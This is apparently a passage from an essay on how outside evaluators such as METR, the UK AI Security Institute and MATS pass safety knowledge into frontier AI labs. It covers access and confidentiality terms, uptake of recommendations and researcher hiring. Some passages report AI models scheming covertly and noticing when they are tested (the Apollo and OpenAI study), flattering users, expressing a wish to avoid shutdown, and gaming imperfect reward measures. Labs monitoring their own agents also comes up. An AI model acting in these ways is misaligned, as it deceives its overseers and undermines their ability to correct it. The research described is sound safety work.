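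Knowledge brokers can bring knowledge into an organisation to change what it does, as a pharmacist does when helping a care home follow a guideline. METR has done some of this, as when it advised OpenAI on how to test a model before release. Much of its work, though, takes knowledge out of the labs, because it writes for governments and the public as well as for companies. That can also be brokering, but it is not meant to change what the labs do.

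The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, now partners with and funds METR. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts online for its users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It also reported that the UK institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes. These fixes are a form of uptake, although a report of a flaw in one product is closer to a repair request than to a research finding that a lab could apply elsewhere.

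The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. It brings together staff from competing labs, publishes on safety practices and started a $10 million fund for outside research. It has supplied some shared terms, such as "methodology review" for an outside check on how a company ran its tests. Because its members are the labs, it is better placed to pass a practice from one lab to another than to speak for outside researchers.

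Labs also give outsiders direct access, which may mean free use of a model, early use of an unreleased one, or a desk in the office. The table shows how the test applies to each of these.

| Organisation or programme | Broker's jobs it does | Change in lab practice | Does it broker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Manages knowledge, and in some projects helps lab staff improve their methods | OpenAI changed its tests of an open model in 2025 | Sometimes, alongside its main work of evaluation |
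| UK AI Security Institute | Manages knowledge by testing, and supports outside groups with money | OpenAI repaired some safeguards in 2025 | In part |
| CAISI | Manages knowledge by testing | OpenAI fixed two security flaws in 2025 | Only one job is clear, though it brought about uptake |
| Frontier Model Forum | Links labs and publishes shared terms and practices | Hard to separate from what its members would have done anyway | Yes between labs, but less between labs and outsiders |
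| Labs' access programmes | Link outsiders to lab staff and systems | Depends on what the visitors do and who listens | They make brokering possible but do not do it |

CAISI's place in the table shows that an organization can meet one half of the test without meeting the other. Someone who finds a serious flaw and tells the right engineer may change more in a day than a broker running workshops does in a year.

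### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In the most ambitious access arrangement so far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents the companies used internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out in May.

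METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, under which METR needed companies' approval for what it published about them.

The companies still had considerable power. Any of them could have left silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. They could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with companies influenced its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on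 the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A pilot probably needed some of these concessions, but comparisons can be useful to the people who have to improve. In the EMBRACE trial, each care home could see its results beside everyone else's.

A related project began when an Anthropic employee proposed a collaboration with METR. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company, with access to internal systems, studying how it monitors its own agents. METR's *Progress Report* calls this the most unusual part of the evidence behind the risk assessment. The employee acted as a gatekeeper, and an outsider probably could not have arranged the visit without one.

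METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company pilot in late 2026, but parts of it were in use again sooner. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company supplied updated answers to key questions from the pilot's questionnaire. By October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks studying OpenAI's internal monitoring, much as METR's researcher had done at Anthropic. METR had carried a way of working with outsiders from one lab to another, which makes it an itinerant broker in Gould and Fernandez's scheme. The pilot's public summary sets out the terms in detail but records no change that a company made after reading its private report.

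### Later terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Editorial independence did not increase steadily after the pilot. METR (2026) published its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In September, Anthropic could review and edit a summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR (2026) signed off on the final wording. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they kept their conclusions, but an evaluator who knows a company holds a veto may choose milder words from the start.

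By the time that review appeared in October, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

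From August to October, METR staff assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

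Two and a half people working 37.5 hours a week for eleven weeks is about 1,030 hours, or 18 times what each Canadian health department received from its broker in a year. Contact time was therefore not the constraint it had been in the broker trials. But METR spent those hours finding out what was happening at Anthropic, whereas a broker would have spent many of them helping Anthropic's staff use research from elsewhere.

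### Two ideas traced through the action cycle

Outsiders helped develop the idea of frontier safety policies, in which a lab says which dangerous abilities would make its current protections inadequate and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was still called ARC Evals, proposed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content.

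A smaller and better-documented case concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) OpenAI released in 2025. Because anyone can retrain such a model, OpenAI first tested whether a malicious person could make it dangerous that way, and asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and later checked what OpenAI had done about them.

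The table follows both ideas through the phases of the action cycle, though neither group of people set out to use it.

| Phase | Frontier safety policies | Tests of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem | Labs had broad principles about caution but few specific commitments | OpenAI had to judge whether retraining could push the model past its own danger threshold |
| Select the knowledge | Early ideas about testing for dangerous abilities, in a field METR called very new | METR's experience of evaluation, applied to OpenAI's draft paper, data descriptions and test transcripts |
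| Adapt it to the setting | Sample wording that each lab could rewrite | Only advice that OpenAI could follow within 14 business days was in scope |
| Assess barriers | Cautious labs might slow down while others rushed ahead | Reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to clear up questions before giving advice |
| Choose and carry out interventions | Consultation, then a public guide | Recommendations to the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with six marked as urgent |
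| Monitor use | METR lists the policies and compares their contents | OpenAI reported what it had adopted, and METR checked the published paper |
| Evaluate outcomes | Difficult, because the policies are meant to prevent events that have not happened | Nobody can rerun the release decision without the advice |
| Sustain use | Labs revise the policies, and Anthropic publishes regular risk reports | The review covered a single model |

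Safety policies spread quickly. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and by February 2025 METR had listed policies from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The policies affected what at least some labs did, unlike the leg ulcer protocol in the third Ontario region, which went unused. OpenAI, for example, designed its experiments on gpt-oss-120b to check the model against the Preparedness Framework's thresholds.

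It is much harder to say how much of this METR caused. According to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic announced its policy on 19 September 2023. ARC Evals published its post a week later, so the post cannot have prompted the policy. ARC Evals had already been consulting several parties about the idea, however, so it and Anthropic's staff may have influenced each other in private. By then, politicians in Britain and California were also discussing responsible scaling, and several companies had promised the White House that they would test for some dangerous abilities. Labs would probably have adopted some testing policy anyway. METR may have made the policies more specific and more alike, which is useful because it lets outsiders compare them.

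A threshold in a lab's policy also gives outsiders something to check, although the lab still decides whether it has reached the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after the October assessment and wrote that one of the policy's thresholds seemed to have been crossed already.

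The gpt-oss review is firmer evidence of uptake. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. For example, it reran its models on a corrected version of a biology test and published figures on how often the model refused harmful requests. METR's own table adds up to eight adopted recommendations, possibly because METR counted one urgent item as only partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
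|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out what the model can do | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| **All** | **17** | **8** |

METR counted five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented, but only three of the other eleven. OpenAI may have followed METR's priorities, or it may have already found the urgent items convincing. Other outside reviewers were giving advice at the same time, and OpenAI's researchers may have thought of some improvements themselves. Even so, a list of requests made before the final experiments and checked afterwards is much better evidence of influence than most brokers have. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had recorded in advance which experiments it already planned to run.

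None of this shows that the advice changed the decision to release the model. OpenAI concluded that the default version did not reach its threshold for high capability in any of the three areas it tracks. A better test still changes practice even when it leads to the same decision, because it gives that decision a firmer basis.

In 2025, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI supplied the training method and Apollo did much of the testing. They reported that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests, though the models sometimes realised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall. Specialists on both sides worked on the problem together, so they didn't need a gatekeeper to bring outside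 ideas into the lab. Katz and Tushman's study of an industrial laboratory suggests that this direct contact suits research better. But the experiment used specially trained versions of the models, so its success doesn't show that the method was taken up in the products people use.

### Partial insiders

Each of these projects gave someone who was not a lab employee some of an employee's access, information or influence. Some people in AI safety have begun to argue that such partial insiders deserve more attention, because funders and researchers tend to sort every project into work for labs or work for outsiders.

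The argument starts with the different parts of employment at a lab, which don't have to be provided together. An employee may be able to examine a model's weights and training data, use a lot of computing power, know what the company plans to train next, and argue with the people who make decisions. An employee usually also has shares, a confidentiality agreement and friends at work. A lab could let a university researcher study a model's internal workings without telling her about its next product, or show an evaluator its safety records without giving her a financial stake in its success.

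Suppose an outside researcher has a method for detecting deception that works on openly available models. She could work out that she needs two weeks of access to one model's internal activity and an engineer who can answer questions, and ask a lab for that, rather than conclude that only a lab can take the method further. If the small trial goes well, she and the lab will have a reason to try something larger. A record of keeping confidences would help her case, as would an organisation that can sign contracts and protect data.

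Full-time lab employees also learn less than outsiders may imagine. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that employees mostly learn about their own company and that some companies restrict information internally. Because these companies already limit what their staff can see, it is easier to imagine them giving a visitor limited access. However, more kinds of access make security harder to manage, and a lab that has been lax with its own employees might reasonably hesitate to add visitors.

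The argument is persuasive about access but covers uptake less fully. A visiting researcher could get everything she needs for an excellent paper and still, like Nochur and Allen's appointed gatekeepers, not change how the people around her work. Influence over decisions is probably the hardest part of an employee's position for a lab to give an outsider. An outsider negotiating access could therefore ask the lab to name a person who will decide what to do with the results and a date by which that person will reply.

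She should not have to agree to stay silent in exchange. Unlike an employee, a partial insider can criticise the company in public without risking her job, and she would lose much of that advantage by accepting broad limits on publication.

### Can an evaluator also be a broker?

Judging a lab as an evaluator and helping it as a broker can interfere with each other. Staff who expect a visitor to publish their mistakes may not tell her about their problems. An evaluator who has spent months helping a team may be reluctant to announce that its work is inadequate, especially if she needs the team's goodwill for her next visit.

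Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The piece appeared in September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company embed evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which evaluators, funders and lab researchers are often friends, former colleagues or partners. As an example of how people move between organisations, it cites Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, founded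 the centre that METR came from, and became head of safety at CAISI.

Most of these ties would help a broker, who needs strong connections on both sides. They are a drawback only when METR has to deliver a verdict. Gyges is right that METR cannot do what a bank supervisor does, since a supervisor has legal authority. But METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold suggests that it can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it, which is a more modest but still useful check.

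Clients normally pay their advisers, but an evaluator is harder to trust when the company it evaluates pays it, even if it is honest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, while Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an embedded evaluator, does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

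The two jobs can still support each other. The pharmacists in EMBRACE both audited care and helped improve it. An evaluator also has leverage that the junior English brokers lacked. OpenAI could have ignored METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b, but METR was going to publish a list of what the company had and had not done.

A project could sensibly assign evaluation and advice to different people. An evaluator would identify a weakness and publish a verdict. Someone else, perhaps from another non-profit, would help the lab's engineers find research on the problem and try a solution, but would have no say in the next verdict. The evaluator could then test whether the solution worked. This would cost more than using one group for everything, and it would need enough skilled people for two teams. But it would avoid a weakness of the gpt-oss review, in which METR judged how well OpenAI had followed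 METR's own advice.

### What confidentiality stops

A broker in the Ontario seniors' network who saw a good idea in one organisation could tell another about it that afternoon, but METR often cannot do the same between labs. It sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. If they saw an excellent safety practice at one lab, they might be unable to mention it at a second lab, or even to their own colleagues.

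Confidentiality also limits what readers can learn from published work. OpenAI considered drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a passage from the gpt-oss review that compared the final paper with an earlier draft. The comparison was evidence of whether OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. In the October assessment of Anthropic, the missing evidence mattered much more, and another lab could not have checked METR's reasoning.

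Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Details of how a lab trains its models could help competitors move faster, and details of its defences could help attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but a lab deciding what to share would be right to ask about such incidents.

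Outside researchers can carry their methods from one lab to another. METR can give the same questionnaire to four companies without telling any of them what the others answered, and it can propose to OpenAI the kind of visit it made to Anthropic. If Hansen's findings apply here, this will be enough to transfer simple ideas but not complex ones. To share a complex safety practice, two labs would probably have to talk directly, with the Frontier Model Forum or a government institute as host. A broker can still find out in confidence that both labs have the same problem and ask each for permission to introduce them.

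### When only cautious labs adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 essay, argues that brokers could make things worse if they succeed in getting labs to use more outside research. Without regulation, only cautious labs would adopt new safety measures. The measures would slow those labs down, so reckless labs would take the lead and keep it through their growing advantage in investment and in AI that helps to build AI. The leading labs would then be more dangerous, even though safety research had improved.

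The argument depends on safety measures being burdensome, but many of those that labs take from outsiders are easy to carry out. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which limited any delay to about three weeks. The essay concedes that less burdensome testing would weaken its case, and that careless labs might lose time when their systems fail. However, a three-week limit excludes the measures that would matter most if a model turned out to be very dangerous, such as a long pause in training, and the objection is strong for those measures.

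In a 2023 post, METR recognized the competitive disadvantage that a cautious lab faces. The post suggested that a lab's policy could, in some scenarios, allow it to continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The lab would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. This exception lets the cautious lab keep up but does not make the world safe, and METR presented these lab policies as a first step, not a substitute for regulation.

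The evidence on which companies adopt such practices is mixed. Eight companies, including some with very different reputations for caution, have published safety policies, but publishing a policy requires little of a company. Four companies, not including xAI or Amazon, took part in the Frontier Risk Report. By late 2026, Anthropic was hosting six evaluators with broad access, and OpenAI had hosted two for three weeks. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have promised to work with independent evaluators or auditors, which may narrow these differences. However, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

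Brokers should spend some time on the labs that are hardest to help. A broker that judges its success by how many of its recommendations labs adopt will tend to favour the most cooperative lab, where each recommendation may add least. It could instead offer a less cautious lab one measure that takes little effort and saves the lab some trouble, and build from there.

### When the lab already knows

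Brokers are meant to solve problems of knowledge, but a lab may understand a recommendation and lack the motive to follow it. The one urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached high capability. OpenAI answered that it used a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but did not disclose them or explain the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had evidently understood the request, so this was a pragmatic boundary in Carlile's terms, and a clearer explanation from METR would have made no difference.

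A lab has several reasons to resist advice even when it understands it. Public criteria would make it easier for critics to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Commercial pressure can also affect what research staff do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that reviewers from the policy, communications and legal teams searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

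Motive does not explain every failure. People at labs may know about a measure and favour it but have no time for it. A statement quoted by Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, describes AI development as chaotic and rushed, and both METR and the safety teams at labs as badly short of resources. A broker can help, for example by turning a research method into working code that the lab's engineers can test in an afternoon.

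Outsiders can find out which problem they face by asking the lab for its reasons. OpenAI explained to METR why it had not adopted some recommendations. If a lab replies that a test would take too long, the outsiders can look for a faster one. If the lab has misunderstood the test, they can explain it. If it understands the test, could easily run it and still refuses, brokering can do no more, and the outsiders may have to take the matter to people with more power over the lab. METR has done this in general terms by advising the American government to prepare for the possibility of requiring outside oversight of the largest AI projects.

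## Moving researchers between outside groups and labs

A lab may want to use an outside method but have nobody who can make it work. One solution is to hire the person who devised it. Companies in other industries have long learned from one another this way, and economists have measured how much knowledge people bring to their new employers. AI safety researchers also move between universities, non-profits, government institutes and labs, but there is much less evidence about what their new employers learn from them.

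### What a recruit can bring

Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, which means she learned it through practice and can't fully write it down. Suppose a researcher publishes a method for detecting deception in a model. Her paper gives the formula and the results, but she also knows that the method tends to fail on very short answers, that two obvious improvements took her months and didn't work, and that a suspiciously good score usually means a mistake in the test data. She may not realise she knows some of this until she sees a colleague make a mistake. Hansen's study of product development suggests that people need a close working relationship to pass on such complex knowledge. If she joins a lab, she can work that closely with its engineers. She also brings personal ties, so if the engineers need the original data, she knows whom to ask.

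Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, add that companies are reluctant to share their most valuable techniques, and that a company needs some expertise of its own to recognise and absorb what others know. An experienced recruit helps with both problems. They studied the semiconductor industry in South Korea and Taiwan. Neither country received any American semiconductor patents in 1983, but in 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with Germany's 155.

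Song and colleagues identified 28 engineers who had patented for an American employer and later for a Korean or Taiwanese one. They filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards, and the later patents built on their former employers' work. Interviews in both countries also suggested that such engineers mattered a great deal. But 28 people can't account for the whole boom. Korean and Taiwanese companies also learned through subsidiaries in the United States, and many engineers who moved may never have filed a patent.

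### What patent citations measure

An American patent lists the earlier inventions it builds on. The law requires applicants to disclose the ones they know about, and a patent examiner checks the list and may add more. The patent also names the inventors and the company that owns it. If an engineer appears on one company's patent in 1985 and another's in 1988, she has probably changed employers. Researchers can then count how often each company's later patents cite the other's work.

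Patent citations are an imperfect measure of learning. Examiners may add patents that the inventor never saw. Companies cite some patents to guard against lawsuits and may have strategic reasons to leave others out. They also use many ideas without patenting the result. The method also misses anyone who didn't patent at both companies, such as a recruit who stops inventing and spends her time teaching colleagues, even though she may pass on more knowledge than anyone else.

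A citation shows that someone built a new invention on an old one, which is better evidence of use than a survey answer. It doesn't show that the company put either invention into a product, so health researchers wouldn't count it as uptake.

### How far a recruit's ideas spread

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, asked whether companies make more use of an inventor's earlier patents after hiring her. They took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each by a single inventor who later moved to another company. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical class whose inventor did not move, and counted how often the hiring company cited each patent over 12 years. The table gives the average number of citations per patent per year.

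| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

The numbers are small because they count one company's citations to one patent in one year. Before the move, the hiring company made about one citation a year for every 71 of these patents, and about one for every 25 afterwards.

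Before the move, companies were already citing their future recruits almost three times as often as the comparison inventors (first column), presumably because they tend to hire people whose work interests them. Someone who compared only the years after the move would therefore attribute the whole difference of 0.0335 to hiring. Singh and Agrawal's preferred estimate, which allows for lasting differences between individual patents, was a rise of 0.0283, or 202% of the recruits' starting rate. In the final version of the paper, Singh and Agrawal (2011) put the rise at 219%.

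These patents were already public, so engineers at the hiring company could have read them before the inventor arrived, but they used them much more afterwards. This fits the evidence from medicine that publication alone changes little.

Singh and Agrawal then examined who was making the extra citations, using a smaller sample of 2,543 pairs that were also matched on earlier citations and the inventors' previous careers. The total rise in citations in this sample was 0.0296.

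| Who cited the recruit's earlier patents | Rise in citations per patent per year | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or with co-inventors | 0.0135 | 46% |
| People who had patented with the recruit, working without her | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the company | 0.0095 | 32% |

Almost half of the rise came from the recruit continuing her own line of work at the new company. Eight years later, she still accounted for more than a third of the company's citations to her old patents, although Singh and Agrawal had expected her share to shrink quickly as colleagues learned from her. However, the first row includes some learning by others, because patents she wrote with new colleagues count as hers.

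The study can't prove that hiring caused the rise in citations, because a company entering a new field may hire an expert and start reading the field's patents at the same time. In the closely matched sample, citations jumped when the inventor moved and had not been climbing beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Singh and Agrawal warn that while recruits are explaining their old work to colleagues, they aren't inventing anything new. A company that wants new patents may therefore do better to let them invent. The case for teaching is stronger when a recruit brings a safety method that protects people only if the team training the main model uses it.

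### When a recruit adds something new

The value of a recruit also depends on what the company already knows. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring company relied less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was distant from the company's, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core technology.

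By this account, a lab with a large interpretability team (which studies how models work internally) gains useful labour by hiring another interpretability researcher, but may learn little from her. It might learn more from someone who has spent ten years investigating industrial accidents. The third condition is less encouraging, because a recruit may find it easiest to introduce new ideas outside a company's core work, where fewer people have settled habits to defend. A lab could give her a small team and let her build an excellent monitoring system while the people who train its main models carry on as before.

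### What the old employer gets back

When a researcher leaves for a lab, the group she leaves can still gain from the move. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, looked for knowledge flowing back to the employer that lost someone. They suggest that former colleagues may stay friends and keep talking, or that the people left behind may start paying attention to the new employer's work because they know someone there.

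Corredoira and Rosenkopf studied 154 semiconductor companies and identified 450 moves by inventors between them from 1980 to 1994. For every pair of companies in every year, they counted how often the first cited the second, and checked whether the first had lost an inventor to the second in the previous five years. They allowed for business alliances, inventors moving in the opposite direction, similarity of technology and earlier citations.

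Companies that lost an inventor to a distant company made about 25% more citations to that company. There was no significant effect when the two companies were in the same American metropolitan area or the same foreign country. Corredoira and Rosenkopf think that neighbouring companies already hear about each other's work through professional meetings, shared suppliers and friends, so one more contact adds little. The finding is less secure than Singh and Agrawal's, because some alternative statistical models showed a weaker effect or none.

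Much of AI safety resembles the second case. Transformer points out that Berkeley and San Francisco are only 13 miles apart, and the field's close social ties already connect many outside groups to the labs. A Berkeley non-profit that loses someone to Anthropic probably gains few new contacts. A university group in another country could gain more if its former member finds time to pass ideas on, but busy people often don't. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, describes a lab safety researcher who offered to read his long outline and perhaps pass it to colleagues, but never got back to him, even after a reminder.

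### Routes into and out of labs

The simplest way for researchers to join a lab is to take an ordinary job there. Labs hire doctoral students, professors, and staff from non-profits and other labs. Some researchers come on secondment or as visitors with limited access, like the partial insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Fellowships are a more organised route. The Summer 2026 programme at MATS, a non-profit, was the largest it had run. It matched 120 fellows with 100 mentors or with research groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Fellows work on a project for about three months, and some stay for another six months or more. In 2026 MATS began moving to three programmes a year. The autumn programme, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, paid $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships,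 which let each company see how outsiders work before deciding whether to hire them.

MATS publishes the most placement figures, but it doesn't report moves into labs separately. In 2025 it reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK institute, RAND, METR and other non-profits. By 2026 MATS had trained more than 500 people and still gave the share as 80%. Estimating how much knowledge fellows carry into labs would require knowing how many joined labs and what they work on.

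In an earlier follow-up, MATS tracked people who had stayed on for an extension after a 2024 programme. Five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding. The group was small (possibly only 18 people, judging from the percentages), five months is a short time to find such a job, and labs have grown since. Still, the result shows that a high overall placement rate can coincide with a low rate of entry into labs.

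In late 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni about what they owed to the programme, and 123 replied. Of these, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who have done well are more likely to answer such a survey. Even so, alumni named résumés, connections and references together more than twice as often as skill, which suggests that fellowships work partly by helping employers choose whom to hire. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, so admission alone is a signal to employers.

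Placements are an unreliable measure of knowledge transfer for another reason. When an Anthropic researcher mentors a fellow, the fellow learns Anthropic's way of working. If Anthropic then hires her, it gains a capable researcher whose ideas may be close to those it already had. According to Song and colleagues, a company learns least from such recruits. If she goes to a university or a non-profit instead, she takes Anthropic's approach with her. Employers' preferences may strengthen this pattern. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd distinguishes "connectors", who define new research agendas, from "iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, though Kidd thinks this is starting to change as organisations grow and AI coding agents make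 the engineering easier.

Researchers also move from labs to outside groups. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. They know how a lab trains and tests its models, so they can tell which questions to ask and which answers sound evasive. An evaluator without such staff would have to learn how labs train and test models from the company it was evaluating.

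### Four researchers who moved

Published papers let readers compare what some researchers did before and after a move. One test, based on the inventor studies, is whether teams other than the recruit's own took up the method.

Collin Burns was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he and three colleagues published a method for finding what a language model represents as true without relying on its answers. It searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns then joined OpenAI, and in December 2023 he was the first author of a paper on "weak-to-strong generalization". He and his colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, to imitate people supervising a model more capable than they are. The strong model often did better than the weaker one.

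Both papers are about getting correct answers from a model when nobody can check them, but they use quite different techniques, so Burns seems to have brought a problem to OpenAI more than a method. The move helped the research, because the second paper used versions of GPT-4 that an outsider could not have retrained. That doesn't show that the teams building OpenAI's products changed anything as a result.

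Ethan Perez is a clearer case of a researcher continuing a line of work after a move. As a doctoral student at New York University, he worked with DeepMind researchers on using one language model to write questions that would elicit offensive replies from another. They published the method in early 2022, after finding tens of thousands of such replies from a single chatbot. By the end of that year, Perez was at Anthropic, where he and many colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. These covered a wider range of behaviors, including whether a model flattered its users and whether it expressed a wish to avoid being shut down.

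The long list of co-authors shows that many people at Anthropic worked with this method, but Singh and Agrawal would still count that paper as the recruit's own use. Their stricter test would require a team with none of the paper's authors to adopt model-written tests because of Perez's work. That would be hard to establish, since other researchers were likely to try the same thing once models could write fluent questions. Perez is also an awkward example of outside knowledge entering a lab, because he had developed the earlier method with another lab.

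Jan Leike moved from one lab to another, which is closer to what the inventor studies examined. He co-led the OpenAI team behind the weak-to-strong paper and left in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team. He joined Anthropic that month and announced that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalization, among other things. By January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, he was co-leading Anthropic's alignment science work. The research programme had followed him to a competitor, much as patents followed the inventors in Singh and Agrawal's data. Anthropic could have started similar work from the OpenAI paper without him, but his arrival gave the subject a senior advocate and a team.

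Jacob Hilton moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI, where he worked on reinforcement learning (training by reward) from 2018 to 2023, to the Alignment Research Center, which he now runs. At OpenAI he co-wrote a study of how a model trained to score well on an imperfect measure of human approval can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. At the centre he has worked on more mathematical questions, such as how to estimate the chance that a model will produce an output too rare for ordinary testing to find. Both lines of work concern failures that a good average score can hide. The later work used small models and didn't depend on access to a lab, so Hilton probably brought experience and judgement from OpenAI more than any particular technique.

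None of the four cases passes the test on public evidence. That is weak evidence against hiring, because labs rarely say which teams use a method or where it came from, and a safety technique could spread widely inside a company without any public record of it. Adoption may also be more abrupt at a lab than at a semiconductor company. If a lab trains one main model, a single decision can apply a method to everything it sells, whereas engineering groups at a semiconductor company have to be persuaded one after another to use a patented idea. A lab could settle the question by naming, in the report it publishes with each model, the teams that used a method and the earlier work they drew on.

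### What outside groups lose

Labs usually want to hire the people an outside group most needs to keep. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of an inventor's work helped determine who moved. Higher pay also attracts researchers to labs. The average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

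Losing such people can do lasting damage. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite research on Silicon Valley law firms, which were more likely to close after partners left for other firms. Research on Dutch accounting firms found a similar risk, especially when staff left in groups for a firm nearby. Unlike lawyers and accountants, researchers mostly don't take clients with them, but a senior researcher may take a grant application, a reputation that attracts students and the only working knowledge of a piece of software. A non-profit with ten researchers could lose a whole line of work when one of them joins a lab that already has thousands of employees.

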